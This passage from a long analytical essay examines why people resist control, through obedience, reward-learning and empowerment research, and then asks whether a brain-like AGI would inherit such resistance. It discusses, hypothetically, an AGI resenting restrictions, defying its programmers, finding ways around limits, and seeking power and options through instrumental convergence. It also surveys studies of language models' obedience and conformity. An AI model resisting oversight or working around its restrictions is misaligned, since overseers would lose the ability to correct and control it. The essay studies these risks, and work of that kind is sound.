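This looks like reactance, but anyone who hears the fourth prompt has already resisted the other three and may be determined to stop. To avoid this problem, Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Megan Birney gave different participants different prompts in a 2014 study. The task was unpleasant but harmless: choosing insulting words for increasingly pleasant groups of people. Participants persisted longer after a prompt that appealed to the needs of the experiment than after being told they had no choice. People may therefore obey an authority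 because they believe in its purpose, and start to resist when it relies on orders alone.

Outside the laboratory too, people who consider an authority legitimate report obeying it more. Tom Tyler found this in surveys of Chicago residents in the 1980s, even after accounting for how likely they thought they were to be caught breaking the law. But law-abiding people may also think better of the police because they have had less trouble with them.

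Police experiments avoid this problem. In 2013 Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues reported a trial in Queensland, Australia, in which police stopped drivers for breath tests. At randomly chosen checkpoints, the officers followed a script that explained the reason for the test, invited questions and thanked the driver. These drivers thought the police treated them more fairly, and were more satisfied with the police, than drivers at the other checkpoints. Yet when Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland, it did not increase trust in the police, and drivers were less satisfied. MacQueen and Bradford later suggested that some officers had resented the way their managers imposed the experiment on them.

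### Reasons and expectations

Giving a reason can make people more likely to agree to a request, even when the reason adds almost no information. In 1978 Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When she had five pages, 60 per cent of people let her go first if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said only that she had to make copies. When she had 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed whether she gave no reason or said she had to make copies, but 42 per cent agreed if she said she was in a rush. People seem to consider a reason more carefully when agreeing will inconvenience them more.

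Reasons may also affect how people feel about doing what they're told. Reeve and Cheon cite a 1994 laboratory experiment by Deci and colleagues, who gave people the boring task of watching for dots on a screen. The experimenters varied whether they explained why the task was useful, acknowledged that it was dull and avoided controlling language. With at least two of these supports, people were more likely to carry on when they no longer had to, and those who did tended to be the ones who enjoyed the task and thought it worthwhile. With fewer supports, people who carried on tended to feel worse about it, as if they were doing it out of guilt.

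People's expectations also affect whether they experience an instruction as control. In a 2015 study that Reeve and Cheon describe, schoolchildren heard in advance either that a new teacher was more interested in children's ideas than in her own, or that she balanced the two. Those who heard the first description later found her more supportive and got on better with her. In another study that Ryan and colleagues describe, Chinese fifth-graders found the same strict teacher behaviour less controlling and less hurtful than American fifth-graders did. But in both countries, the children who felt controlled were less motivated.

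This suggests that people learn which orders are normal and resist an order more when it goes beyond what they expect. A soldier may accept a sergeant's orders about his haircut but be furious if a neighbour gives the same orders.

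## Evolutionary and learning explanations of the same behaviour

People may learn which orders to tolerate and still have an evolved tendency to resent the others. An evolutionary explanation has to show how wanting choices, or fighting for them, helped people's ancestors survive and raise children. At least five answers are plausible, and they lead to different predictions about when people should care most about having choices.

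### What a drive for autonomy could be for

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to argue that people value being prepared. An animal pulls away from fire because it hurts, without working out its risk of dying, and people want the corkscrew without working out how it will affect the rest of their lives. A liking for options could be a similar shortcut, leading people to keep useful things within reach before they know what they will need.

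If people value options because they might need them later, they should mind losing one even when nobody is taking it away, and mind more when the future is uncertain. In 2004 Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had people earn money by clicking on three doors on a screen. When neglected doors began to shrink and disappear, people wasted clicks on keeping them open, even when told what the doors paid. But Shin and Ariely's last experiment suggested that people were avoiding a loss more than seeking flexibility.

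The young also learn what their actions do by controlling things. A baby who enjoys moving a mobile will keep kicking until she knows which leg moves it, and may later use what she has learned for something useful. Penton, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of action–outcome contingency on motivation from control*, tested a theory that actions are rewarding in themselves when they give people a strong sense of agency. Early practice can have lasting benefits. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* cites studies in which young monkeys that controlled when they got treats later coped more actively with stress, were less anxious in new situations and explored more than monkeys that got treats regardless of what they did.

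If people seek control in order to practise, they should lose interest in controlling something once they have mastered it, so someone who has driven for twenty years should hardly care who drives.

Resistance may instead protect people from exploitation. A man who decides where his neighbours may fish can keep the best pool for himself. If resistance guards against this, his neighbours should resent his ban far more than a landslide that blocks the same pool, and most of all if he profits from it. Experiments on unfair offers fit this idea. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Sally Blount reported in 1995 that people accepted smaller shares from a random device than from a player who would keep the rest.

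People can also fear exploitation without caring about their freedom. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists concern about deception as a motive separate from threats to freedom. For example, a customer who would happily let a friend choose her car may resist a salesman because she suspects a trick.

Giving in can also invite further demands. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that a quick temper can benefit a person because it makes their threats believable. A fisherman who makes a scene over one stolen fish loses more that day than the fish was worth, but thieves may then leave him alone for years. If people resist to signal that nobody can push them around, they should resist more in front of an audience and against people they will meet again.

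Yet people also resist in private. In a 2009 study by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, 30 to 40 per cent of people refused unfair offers even when only they lost money by refusing, and about as many refused when the other player would never find out. Frank could reply that a temper deters others only if the person can't switch it off. Private anger therefore doesn't refute his theory, but evidence that an audience made no difference at all would count against it.

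In many ape species, strong individuals dominate weaker ones. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in 1993 that in many small human societies, the weaker members jointly dominate anyone who tries to take charge. They mock him, ignore his orders, move away or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, and it could explain why the Hadza and other foragers refuse to take orders.

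If reactance evolved to stop bullies, people should resent a bully even when he leaves them alone, and become bolder when they have allies. Studies of reactance on behalf of others support this only in part, because people who saw themselves as more independent reacted less to restrictions on others than to restrictions on themselves. Stopping a bully is also dangerous and benefits even those who don't help, so it isn't obvious how natural selection would favour whoever confronts him first. Finally, Boehm thought that people held would-be leaders down deliberately, and anyone who can foresee what a tyrant would do has a reason to join in, even without a special instinct.

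### Measuring control in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a way to measure how much control a creature has, which they called empowerment. As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) restates it, empowerment is the most information that a sequence of actions can carry about what the agent observes afterwards. With A for the actions and S for the later state as the agent perceives it, the formula is

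empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state when the agent's action is unknown, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference between them is large when the agent's actions have large, predictable effects on the later state. "Max" means that the calculation uses the mix of actions that makes this difference largest. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

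If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose a woman can step north, south, east or west, or stay where she is. In a narrow east-west corridor, walls block two of these moves, so she can reach three squares and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At a crossroads she can reach five squares, so it is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In two steps, she can reach five squares in the corridor and nine at the crossroads, which raises her empowerment to 2.32 and 3.17 bits.

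Now suppose that a machine ignores her steps and moves her to one of the five squares at random. She could still end up in five places, but knowing which way she tried to step doesn't help us predict where she is, so her empowerment is zero. Her empowerment is also zero if she can't perceive the result. In one simulation that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent that could push a box but not sense it gained no empowerment from being near the box.

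The formula also fits Maier and Seligman's definition of control. A dog with a 90 per cent chance of ending a shock if it presses a panel, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't, has 0.53 bits of empowerment over the shock, while its partner in the inescapable group has none. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) likewise connects empowerment with learned helplessness.

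Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. This fits the finding that people value having choices more than making them. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have produced creatures that act as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal, though they say the evidence is not yet conclusive.

The experiments by Munuera and colleagues allow a rough test of whether people's liking for choice rises with empowerment. People had 1 bit of empowerment when they picked one of two images themselves and 0 bits when the computer picked. The computer then swapped some of their picks. By the formula, swapping 15 per cent of picks reduces the value of choosing freely to 0.39 bits, and swapping 30 per cent reduces it to 0.12. Someone who always wanted the most empowerment would still choose freely every time. If liking for choice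 rose with the number of bits, it should have fallen sharply, but it fell by only about 5 percentage points. People seem to care about choosing without keeping close track of how much they control.

The formula also leaves out much of what people care about. It counts every reachable state equally, so a path into a pit adds as much empowerment as a path to an orchard. A guard who blocks one arm of the crossroads reduces empowerment exactly as much as a fallen tree would. The standard formula was also designed for a single agent, while most reactance involves at least two. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula does not extend directly to several agents that affect one another.

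### How choice could become valuable like money

The learning explanation needs no special function for autonomy. Suppose a diner scores dishes from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely. A dish that someone picks for her at random scores 5 on average. If she picks the better of two dishes, her average rises to about 6.7. After thousands of similar experiences with meals, toys and bus seats, she has learned that having a choice usually leads to a better outcome. She could then come to enjoy being offered a choice, much as people enjoy receiving money.

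People and animals give up rewards for learned signals, so the fact that people give up real rewards in order to choose doesn't rule out a learning explanation. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which animals pick between two options, only one of which shows in advance whether food is coming. Pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it yields only a fifth as much food, although they can't use the information to get more.

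Many researchers think the birds have learned to like the signal for food, while others think information is rewarding in itself. Goldfish can learn to associate signals with food but showed no such preference, so ordinary learning may not be the whole explanation. The dispute closely resembles the one about choice. In both cases, a creature's willingness to give something up for what it likes doesn't show whether the liking is innate.

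Learning could also explain reactance. On this account, reactance is frustration at losing an expected reward, and a person who has sometimes succeeded by fighting back will try it again.

### A learning rule that overrates choice

People might also overvalue choice because of the way they learn, even if they have no special drive for it and it has never brought them more reward. Q-learning, a common learning rule, estimates how good a situation is from the best action available in it. This makes sense for a learner who will take the best action, but it can lead her to overvalue situations that offer a choice when her estimates are imprecise.

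Suppose two images each bring a reward half the time. After a few tries, the learner's estimate for each image is equally likely to be 40 or 60 per cent. If a computer assigns her an image, she expects a reward 50 per cent of the time on average. If she can choose, she expects the higher of her two estimates. That is 60 per cent in three of the four possible combinations and 40 per cent in the other, an average of 55 per cent. Choosing therefore looks better to her, although she will be rewarded half the time either way.

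Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw simulated learners of this kind in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* (2020) and found that the learners preferred to choose. The preference weakened when the learners also gave weight to the worst action they might take. In the example, a learner who put three quarters of the weight on the lower estimate would expect a reward only 47.5 per cent of the time, so she would rather let the computer pick. Zorowitz and colleagues therefore predicted that anxious people would like choosing less.

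Another quirk of learning may have a similar effect. In *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014) had people learn about six images by choosing between pairs of them. In other rounds, with six different images, people had to take the one the experimenters marked. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015) explain in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* that these rounds exactly copied the free ones, so each image people had chosen freely was matched with one that had the same wins and losses. When people later picked between matched images, they preferred the one they had chosen freely, but only if it had won more often than it had lost.

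Cockburn and colleagues concluded that people learn more from a pleasant surprise when it follows their own choice. They consider the preference for free choice a by-product of this mechanism. Niv and colleagues point out that people may just pay more attention when they have to choose than when they follow instructions.

By-products like these don't fit neatly on either side of the dispute about innateness, because the learning mechanism would be innate but the brain's reward function would contain nothing about autonomy.

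However, Q-learning can't fully explain the preference. In experiments by Munuera and colleagues, people took the free option in 66 per cent of trials even when one of their own images always brought a reward and the other never did. Once they had learned which image brought the reward, it was worth exactly as much as the computer's, and their estimates should have contained no errors to inflate the value of choosing.

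Munuera and colleagues then compared several learning models with people's decisions. For 33 of the 41 people who generally preferred to choose, the best model added a bonus to every reward they obtained through their own choice. The model describes their decisions but doesn't explain the origin of the bonus, which could be innate or learned from a lifetime of useful choices. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that such a bonus is hard to distinguish from the stronger learning that Cockburn and colleagues proposed. The experiments therefore count against Q-learning as a complete explanation, but not against the idea that people learn to value choice as they learn to value money.

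### Three facts to explain

Any full explanation has to account for three findings. People choose even when choosing gains them nothing, they often mind restrictions imposed by people more than those that arise by chance, and they come to accept restrictions that are final. In the table, "partly" means the explanation predicts that people will stop fighting a final restriction, but not that they will come to like it.

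| Explanation | Choosing for no gain | Minding people more than chance | Accepting final restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping options open | Yes | No | Partly |
| Practising control | Yes, until mastery | No | Partly |
| Resisting exploitation | No | Yes | Partly |
| Signalling | No | Yes | No |
| Group resistance to dominance | No | Yes | Partly |
| Learned value of choice | Yes | Yes | Partly |

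People prefer picking an image themselves to letting a computer pick it, even though the computer isn't trying to exploit or dominate them. The three social functions alone therefore can't explain this preference. Practice doesn't explain it well either, because the preference did not fade as people got used to the task.

Keeping options open can't explain why the source of a restriction matters. In the lottery experiments, people paid more to avoid a stranger's decision than to avoid a coin toss. Workers resented a minimum more when their employer imposed it than when the experimenters did. But the stranger could hardly have exploited anyone, since people liked both lotteries about equally. People may have an evolved suspicion of others that is active even when it isn't needed, or they may have learned that strangers usually choose badly for them. The effect of the source is also less certain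 than the other facts, because Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux found that a wish for independence from others had no significant effect on how much people valued being in charge.

Final restrictions are a problem for the signalling explanation, because someone who wants a reputation for never giving in should keep protesting after a law is certain to pass. But Laurin and colleagues asked for people's opinions, and a person may protest in public while coming to accept a law in private. Most of the other explanations imply that people should save their energy when they can't win. None of them easily explains why people rated lower speed limits more favourably once the law was certain. Perhaps people find a rule less painful to live with if they convince themselves it is good, but any of these explanations would need that as an extra assumption.

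The learned value of choice does best in the table partly because it is so flexible. Whatever people do, someone can suggest an experience that would have taught them to do it. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to measure the experiences first. For example, if it is right, children whose own choices have usually turned out worse than their parents' choices should like choosing less than other children do.

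### A layered hypothesis

The evidence fits a combination of these explanations better than any one of them. People may have a built-in sensitivity to losing control, learn from experience which kinds of control to expect, and then learn from their culture which of these count as rights.

Suppose a landlord disconnects the thermostat in a tenant's flat but keeps the flat at her usual temperature. When she turns the dial and nothing happens, she is annoyed, much as a baby is when her kicks stop moving a mobile. A tenant who had always lived with centrally controlled heating would not have expected the dial to work and might not care. If the first tenant also believes that people should be free to run their own homes, she may start a petition, and perhaps sign one for a neighbour whose thermostat still works.

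Leotti and colleagues could accept most of this, since they think that experience and culture modify an innate need for control. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* similarly combines an inherent value of choice with expectations of control that people carry from one situation to another. But a theory with three parts can explain almost any result by attributing it to one part or another, so each part needs a test that it could fail.

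The built-in sensitivity to control would be in doubt if infants were just as upset when a flashing light was no longer followed by music as when pulling a string no longer produced it. Their reaction to losing control would then be ordinary disappointment. Researchers could also raise animals from birth in enclosures where choosing between two feeders never brought better or quicker food than using a single one. If these animals showed no liking for choice and did not mind losing control of something they had learned to operate, the sensitivity would probably be learned. If they liked choice and minded losing control as much as other animals do, that would seriously weaken the learning explanation, but it would not rule it out, because any animal could still have learned the benefits of control from moving its own body.

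The role of learned expectations would be doubtful if people resented losing a familiar freedom no more than losing one they had never known about, or if children began to object to many restrictions at the same age, regardless of what they could do. The role of culture would be doubtful if children who moved between societies kept the same ideas about their rights, but the answers of Chinese teenagers in Hong Kong, Australia and the United States suggest that these ideas change.

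The hypothesis as a whole also predicts that upbringing changes which losses of control people mind but never stops them from minding at all. If researchers found a society in which healthy people learned to control something, expected to keep that control and then lost it without any sign of displeasure, they would have to abandon the idea of a built-in layer.

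## What an AGI built on human motivational circuits would inherit

Any innate sensitivity to losing control comes from people's genes, while their expectations and ideas about rights come from experience. Engineers who built an AGI on human motivational circuits could copy only what the genes supply. How strongly the AGI resisted restriction would depend on those circuits and its later experiences.

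### The part that learns and the part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part, and he uses the same division to model brain-like AGI, a hypothetical machine that learns and plans with the same broad algorithms as the human brain. In *Two subsystems*, part of an introductory series he revised in 2026, he estimates that more than 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch. The learning part produces useless output at first, such as random twitches, and becomes useful through experience.

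The steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genes. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another rewards the cortex for getting food when the body is short of it. Different rewards can give similar learning systems different goals. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts in autumn, so the squirrel becomes good at burying nuts. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the rewards.

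The steering system can detect very little beyond simple signals. A mouse's brainstem makes it run when a dark shape grows overhead, because the shape is often a bird. The genes can't link running to the cells in the visual cortex that recognize birds, because the cortex learns from scratch and what each cell represents isn't fixed in advance. For the same reason, the steering system can't detect debt or popularity unless some simpler signal reveals it.

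Freedom is at least as abstract as debt, so if people have an innate reward for control, it can't respond directly to rights or permissions. It would need a simpler trigger, such as muscles that push without moving anything, or a signal from the learning system that an action has stopped working.

### The drives without the childhood

A copy of the steering system would contain rewards but no habits, opinions or memories. In *Two paths forward*, a later post in the series, Byrnes argues that an AGI's values come from both its innate social instincts and its life experience, and that neither is enough alone. To show that a loving upbringing can fail without human instincts, he points to stories of wolves and chimpanzees raised in loving families, which often end with someone losing a limb.

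He also quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, that applies directly to rebellion. People may come to hate whoever takes something they feel entitled to, but only because evolution built that response into them. An AI would not respond this way unless programmers wrote the response into it, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would.

Engineers who copied human circuits wholesale might give an AGI a resentment of being controlled without realising it. Resentment may also not have a circuit of its own. If it is mostly frustration at missing an expected reward, an AGI might get part of it along with the ability to learn from disappointment.

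Byrnes's warning against "slavishly copying" human instincts seems to apply to reactance, which depends partly on a child's body, culture and pace of growing up. Babies object more to restraint once they can crawl, a change that an AGI without a body would not go through. Such an AGI might instead discover freedoms that no child has, such as running a thousand copies of itself. It could also go from almost no freedom to a great deal within hours, whereas parents give children more freedom over many years.

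The copy would probably be incomplete too. Byrnes suggests that researchers might realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that produces 80 per cent of human social behaviour. They could also give the AGI ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain can hold, and Byrnes doesn't know whether the greater intelligence would change what it wanted. Human behaviour is therefore only a rough guide to how such an AGI would behave.

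### Rewards for friends and enemies

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes four innate social rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend's feelings are about oneself, so people want their friends and idols to like and admire them. Both rewards reverse towards enemies, becoming Schadenfreude Reward, which makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights.

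None of these is a reward for choice or control. Byrnes thinks people have many other social drives. His examples include play, love and a drive to feel feared, but not autonomy. He wants to give an AGI versions of only the two friendly rewards. An AGI with nothing else from the human steering system would have no built-in liking for choice.

But the social rewards could produce something that looks like reactance. Workers in experiments gave less when their employer set a minimum, and many said they felt distrusted. Approval Reward could explain this without a drive for freedom, because learning that someone thinks badly of you is unpleasant. An AGI that wanted its programmers' approval might dislike being guarded for the same reason. If it also had the hostile rewards and came to see the programmers as enemies, it might enjoy defying them even when defiance gained it nothing.

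Byrnes would leave the hostile rewards out, but he isn't sure this is possible without side effects. In his theory, people feel compassion partly by briefly simulating what someone else feels, and a mind with no capacity for spite might simulate other people badly. An AGI with human-like compassion might therefore inherit a little hostility.

### What each source would pass on

Since human resistance seems to have several sources, an AGI could inherit some parts of it without the others.

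| Human response | Possible source | What the AGI would inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoying control for its own sake | A reward in the steering system | The enjoyment, if engineers copy the circuit |
| Overrating situations that offer a choice | A quirk of the learning system | The same error, which shrinks with practice |
| Resenting the loss of a particular freedom | A learned expectation | No such resentment until it expects the freedom |
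| Taking pride in independence | Approval from admired people | A wish for approval, which could favour independence or obedience |
| Keeping options open for later | Planning | Nothing extra, since a capable planner would do this anyway |

An innate reward for control would be the hardest to influence by upbringing, because it would not depend on what anyone told the AGI. A circuit that responds to pinned limbs would do nothing in an AGI without limbs, so engineers would have to connect it to something else, such as blocked computer commands. What the AGI minded would then depend on that connection. The human steering system also includes the brainstem cells that make rats passive after long, inescapable stress, so a faithful copy might give up under restriction as well as fight it.

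Simulated learners with imprecise estimates prefer situations that offer a choice, even without any human drive, and an AGI with a brain-like learning system might do the same. This preference comes from a learning error that would shrink as the AGI's estimates improved, so an AGI that had done a task a million times should hardly show it.

The freedoms an AGI expected to have would depend on which ones people had given it and what they had told it. For example, two AGIs with identical circuits might write emails for a company. One has always needed a manager's approval to send them. The other sent them without approval for a year before the company introduced the same rule. By Brehm's theory, only the second has lost a freedom and should feel reactance.

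Programmers could try to keep the AGI's expectations low from the start, but it would go on learning after training ended. Byrnes compares this to children who grow up, move to a distant city and find that other beliefs and behaviour suit them better, whether or not their parents approve. An AGI might similarly notice that other AGIs send emails without approval, or that nothing stops it from doing so.

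An AGI's great ability could also make restrictions harder for it to accept. People tend to accept a restriction once it is final and resist it when they have some chance of overturning it. A very capable AGI might see a way around restrictions that would look final to a person. If it had inherited this human tendency, it would then have more reason to resist than a person in the same position.

Pride in independence is less predictable. Byrnes describes two ways a man might become a proud wine connoisseur. He may admire wine lovers and want them to admire him. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then enjoy seeing himself as one of them. A teenager could likewise become proud of her independence because her favourite singer ignores rules, or because she hates interruptions and warms to anyone who feels the same. An AGI with an innate liking for control could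 therefore become proud of its independence even if the people around it mostly praised obedience.

Byrnes thinks programmers could choose whose approval an AGI wants, which parents of teenagers can't do. The programmers would have less control over how the AGI tried to win that approval. If the people they chose praised bold, original work, the AGI might start to take pride in ignoring advice. People also care about the imagined approval of Jesus or cartoon characters, so an AGI that learned about people from films might want to impress the rebels in those films.

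Designers might even give an AGI some independence deliberately. Byrnes tentatively favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would keep arguing when it thought people were making an important mistake. It would be proud of its own judgement, but it could argue with an instruction and still follow it.

### Options as a means to other goals

Suppose programmers give an AGI the single goal of increasing a bank account's balance. Even without any human drives, it has a reason to avoid restrictions, because they would make it harder to borrow, trade or hack the bank. Agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as resources, safety and freedom to act, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

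The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result for simplified environments. They showed that under certain conditions, most reward functions make it best to keep options open.

For example, an agent can go left to a single room or right to a corridor with three rooms, and must stay in whichever room it enters. If the four rooms are scored at random, the best one is on the right three times in four. So an agent that only wants the best room will usually take the route with more options, even though it doesn't enjoy having them.

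Programmers don't pick goals at random, however, so the proof doesn't show what any particular AGI would do. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges arguments that use such results to predict that AI systems will seek power. Byrnes thinks the tendency to seek power comes from caring about future outcomes, and that other motives can restrain it. For example, an AGI that took pride in keeping its word might keep a promise even if doing so left it with fewer options.

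Planning and a drive for control also predict different behavior. A planner that is certain it will never need an option has no reason to mind losing it. In the brain-imaging study of restricted choices, most students became less generous when a stranger ruled out an option that few of them wanted. They met a different stranger each time, so their reaction could not have been an attempt to change how that stranger treated them in later rounds. If an AGI reacted in the same way, sensible planning alone would not explain it.

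### What the human price of choice would imply

In the experiments that measured how much of a reward people would give up to decide for themselves, they gave up between about 5 and 17 per cent on average. The following invented example shows what a preference of that strength would mean in an AGI.

An AGI gets 100 points of reward for a job that it plans itself. Following someone else's plan is no harder and no less useful, but the AGI values planning the job itself by an extra share p. If the restricted job pays R points, the AGI accepts the restriction when

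R > 100 × (1 + p)

An AGI that places a 5 per cent premium on following its own plan would give up a plan worth 100 points for anything over 105. With a 17 per cent premium, it would need more than 117. If it applied that premium to each job separately, 118 points a job would be enough to make it follow other people's plans for ten thousand jobs in a row.

That last step is the doubtful one. The people in the lottery experiments gave up one trivial decision for pennies and kept every other freedom, so their choices are weak evidence of how someone would behave after losing most of her freedoms. Brehm expected reactance to grow with the share of a person's freedoms under threat. The essay experiment gives this some support, since women who expected their partner to make five decisions for them resisted far more than women who expected only one.

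Lifelong restriction also removes options whose value nobody can know yet, whereas people in a lottery know all the possible prizes in advance. An experimenter who offers to buy someone's choice still lets her decide whether to sell it, but someone who has no say in the restriction may not see it as a trade at all.

The reaction could also be weaker than the laboratory figures suggest. People get used to restrictions, and those who have never had a freedom may not miss it. People also differ widely from the average, and some participants in the lottery experiment would have paid not to choose. If these differences come partly from innate settings, the strength of the AGI's reaction would depend heavily on whose settings the engineers copied. That choice would matter even more if they ran the same AGI on thousands of computers, since every copy would start with the same settings.

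### Whether intelligence brings autonomy with it

Some writers think an AGI would resist control whichever circuits engineers copy. Giuffrida (2026), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues that intelligence depends on solving problems, that solving problems requires autonomy, and that autonomous agents "inherently resist containment and control". On this view, an AI doesn't need human-like drives to try to preserve itself and its autonomy, because intelligent systems normally do so.

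The argument seems to use "autonomy" to mean both the freedom to work out how to reach a goal and an objection to someone else setting that goal. Solving problems requires the freedom, but it doesn't obviously require the objection. A taxi driver, for example, needs to be free to find a way round a traffic jam, because nobody can tell her every turn in advance, but she still drives to the address the passenger gave her.

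A more careful version would say that a capable agent comes to value options because they help with nearly everything. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes a similar claim about people and derives even fun from the pursuit of empowerment, though it accepts that empowerment can't be the only value, because then organisms would never mate. This version is plausible, but it is a form of instrumental convergence, so it gives an AGI a reason to resist a restriction only if the restriction gets in the way of its goals.

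Early learning may be an exception. Byrnes thinks an AGI would need an innate reward for curiosity at first, because it would not yet know why information is useful. A reward for making things happen could similarly lead it to find out what its actions do. If so, engineers might have to build in some liking for control to get an intelligent machine at all. But a learner can enjoy practising control without resenting an occasional order, and it might need the reward only until it had learned that control is useful.

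Giuffrida also says that autonomous behaviour intensifies as AI systems become more capable. Research on how language models respond to disagreement gives this only mixed support. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them arguments for other positions. Older or smaller models generally stopped adopting the suggested position when it was more than about 2.3 to 3.6 points from their own. For newer models, the limit was higher, at about 4 to 4.6 points, but they resisted more sharply beyond it. In group discussions, the more capable models kept their positions against a majority but changed them when everyone else disagreed. These results test Giuffrida's claim only indirectly, because changing one's mind about a dilemma is different from accepting a restriction.

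### Why language models test a different route

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and developers then train them to be helpful. The models have no copy of the human hypothalamus. When a model defies an order, it may be reproducing how people do so in its training text. That would show that models can pick up human reactions from text, but reveal little about what copied circuits would do.

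In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. In some trials they told it which kind to write. In others they said it could choose, but that one kind would be more useful to them. Its ratings moved towards the side it had argued, and further when it had been told it could choose. Lehr and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self.

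In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues replied that an essay shifts GPT-4o's ratings whoever wrote it, and that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can have large effects. Lehr and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, rejected the criticism and offered new data. Whoever is right, GPT-4o moved towards the side it had to argue even when it was ordered to argue it, while the women in Sensenig and Brehm's essay experiment moved away from a side that someone imposed on them. But this was not a test of reactance, since the researchers never led GPT-4o to expect a choice and then took it away.

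Other models have sometimes shifted away from a conclusion when pressed to accept it. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, gave small open models 36 scenarios in which someone pushed for a conclusion without offering any relevant facts. Llama 3.1 8B then rated the conclusion 8.6 percentage points less likely on average. But its choices and recommended actions hardly changed, and it gave the same choice in three identical trials less than half the time. Qwen3 8B's choices and recommendations shifted towards what the person wanted. Guo and Cui call movement against pressure "reactance", but nobody in their scenarios restricted what the models could do.

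Obedience is also easy to find in LLMs. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) reports that result from tests of 11 models. This seems to count against the idea that intelligent systems inherently resist control, but the models' training data probably included descriptions of Milgram's famous study, so they may have been reproducing its results.

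In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of some lines. The model never conformed when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt said it was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed 83 per cent of the time, sometimes after stating the right answer. A model trained on text about reactance could similarly produce the textbook result once it recognised the experiment.

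A brain-like AGI could read the same books as people without picking up the same behaviour. Byrnes points out that high-functioning sociopaths can correctly answer questions about honour and justice without being moved by either. If an AGI had no reward that made freedom attractive and no goal that freedom served, it could learn everything people have written about freedom without wanting it.
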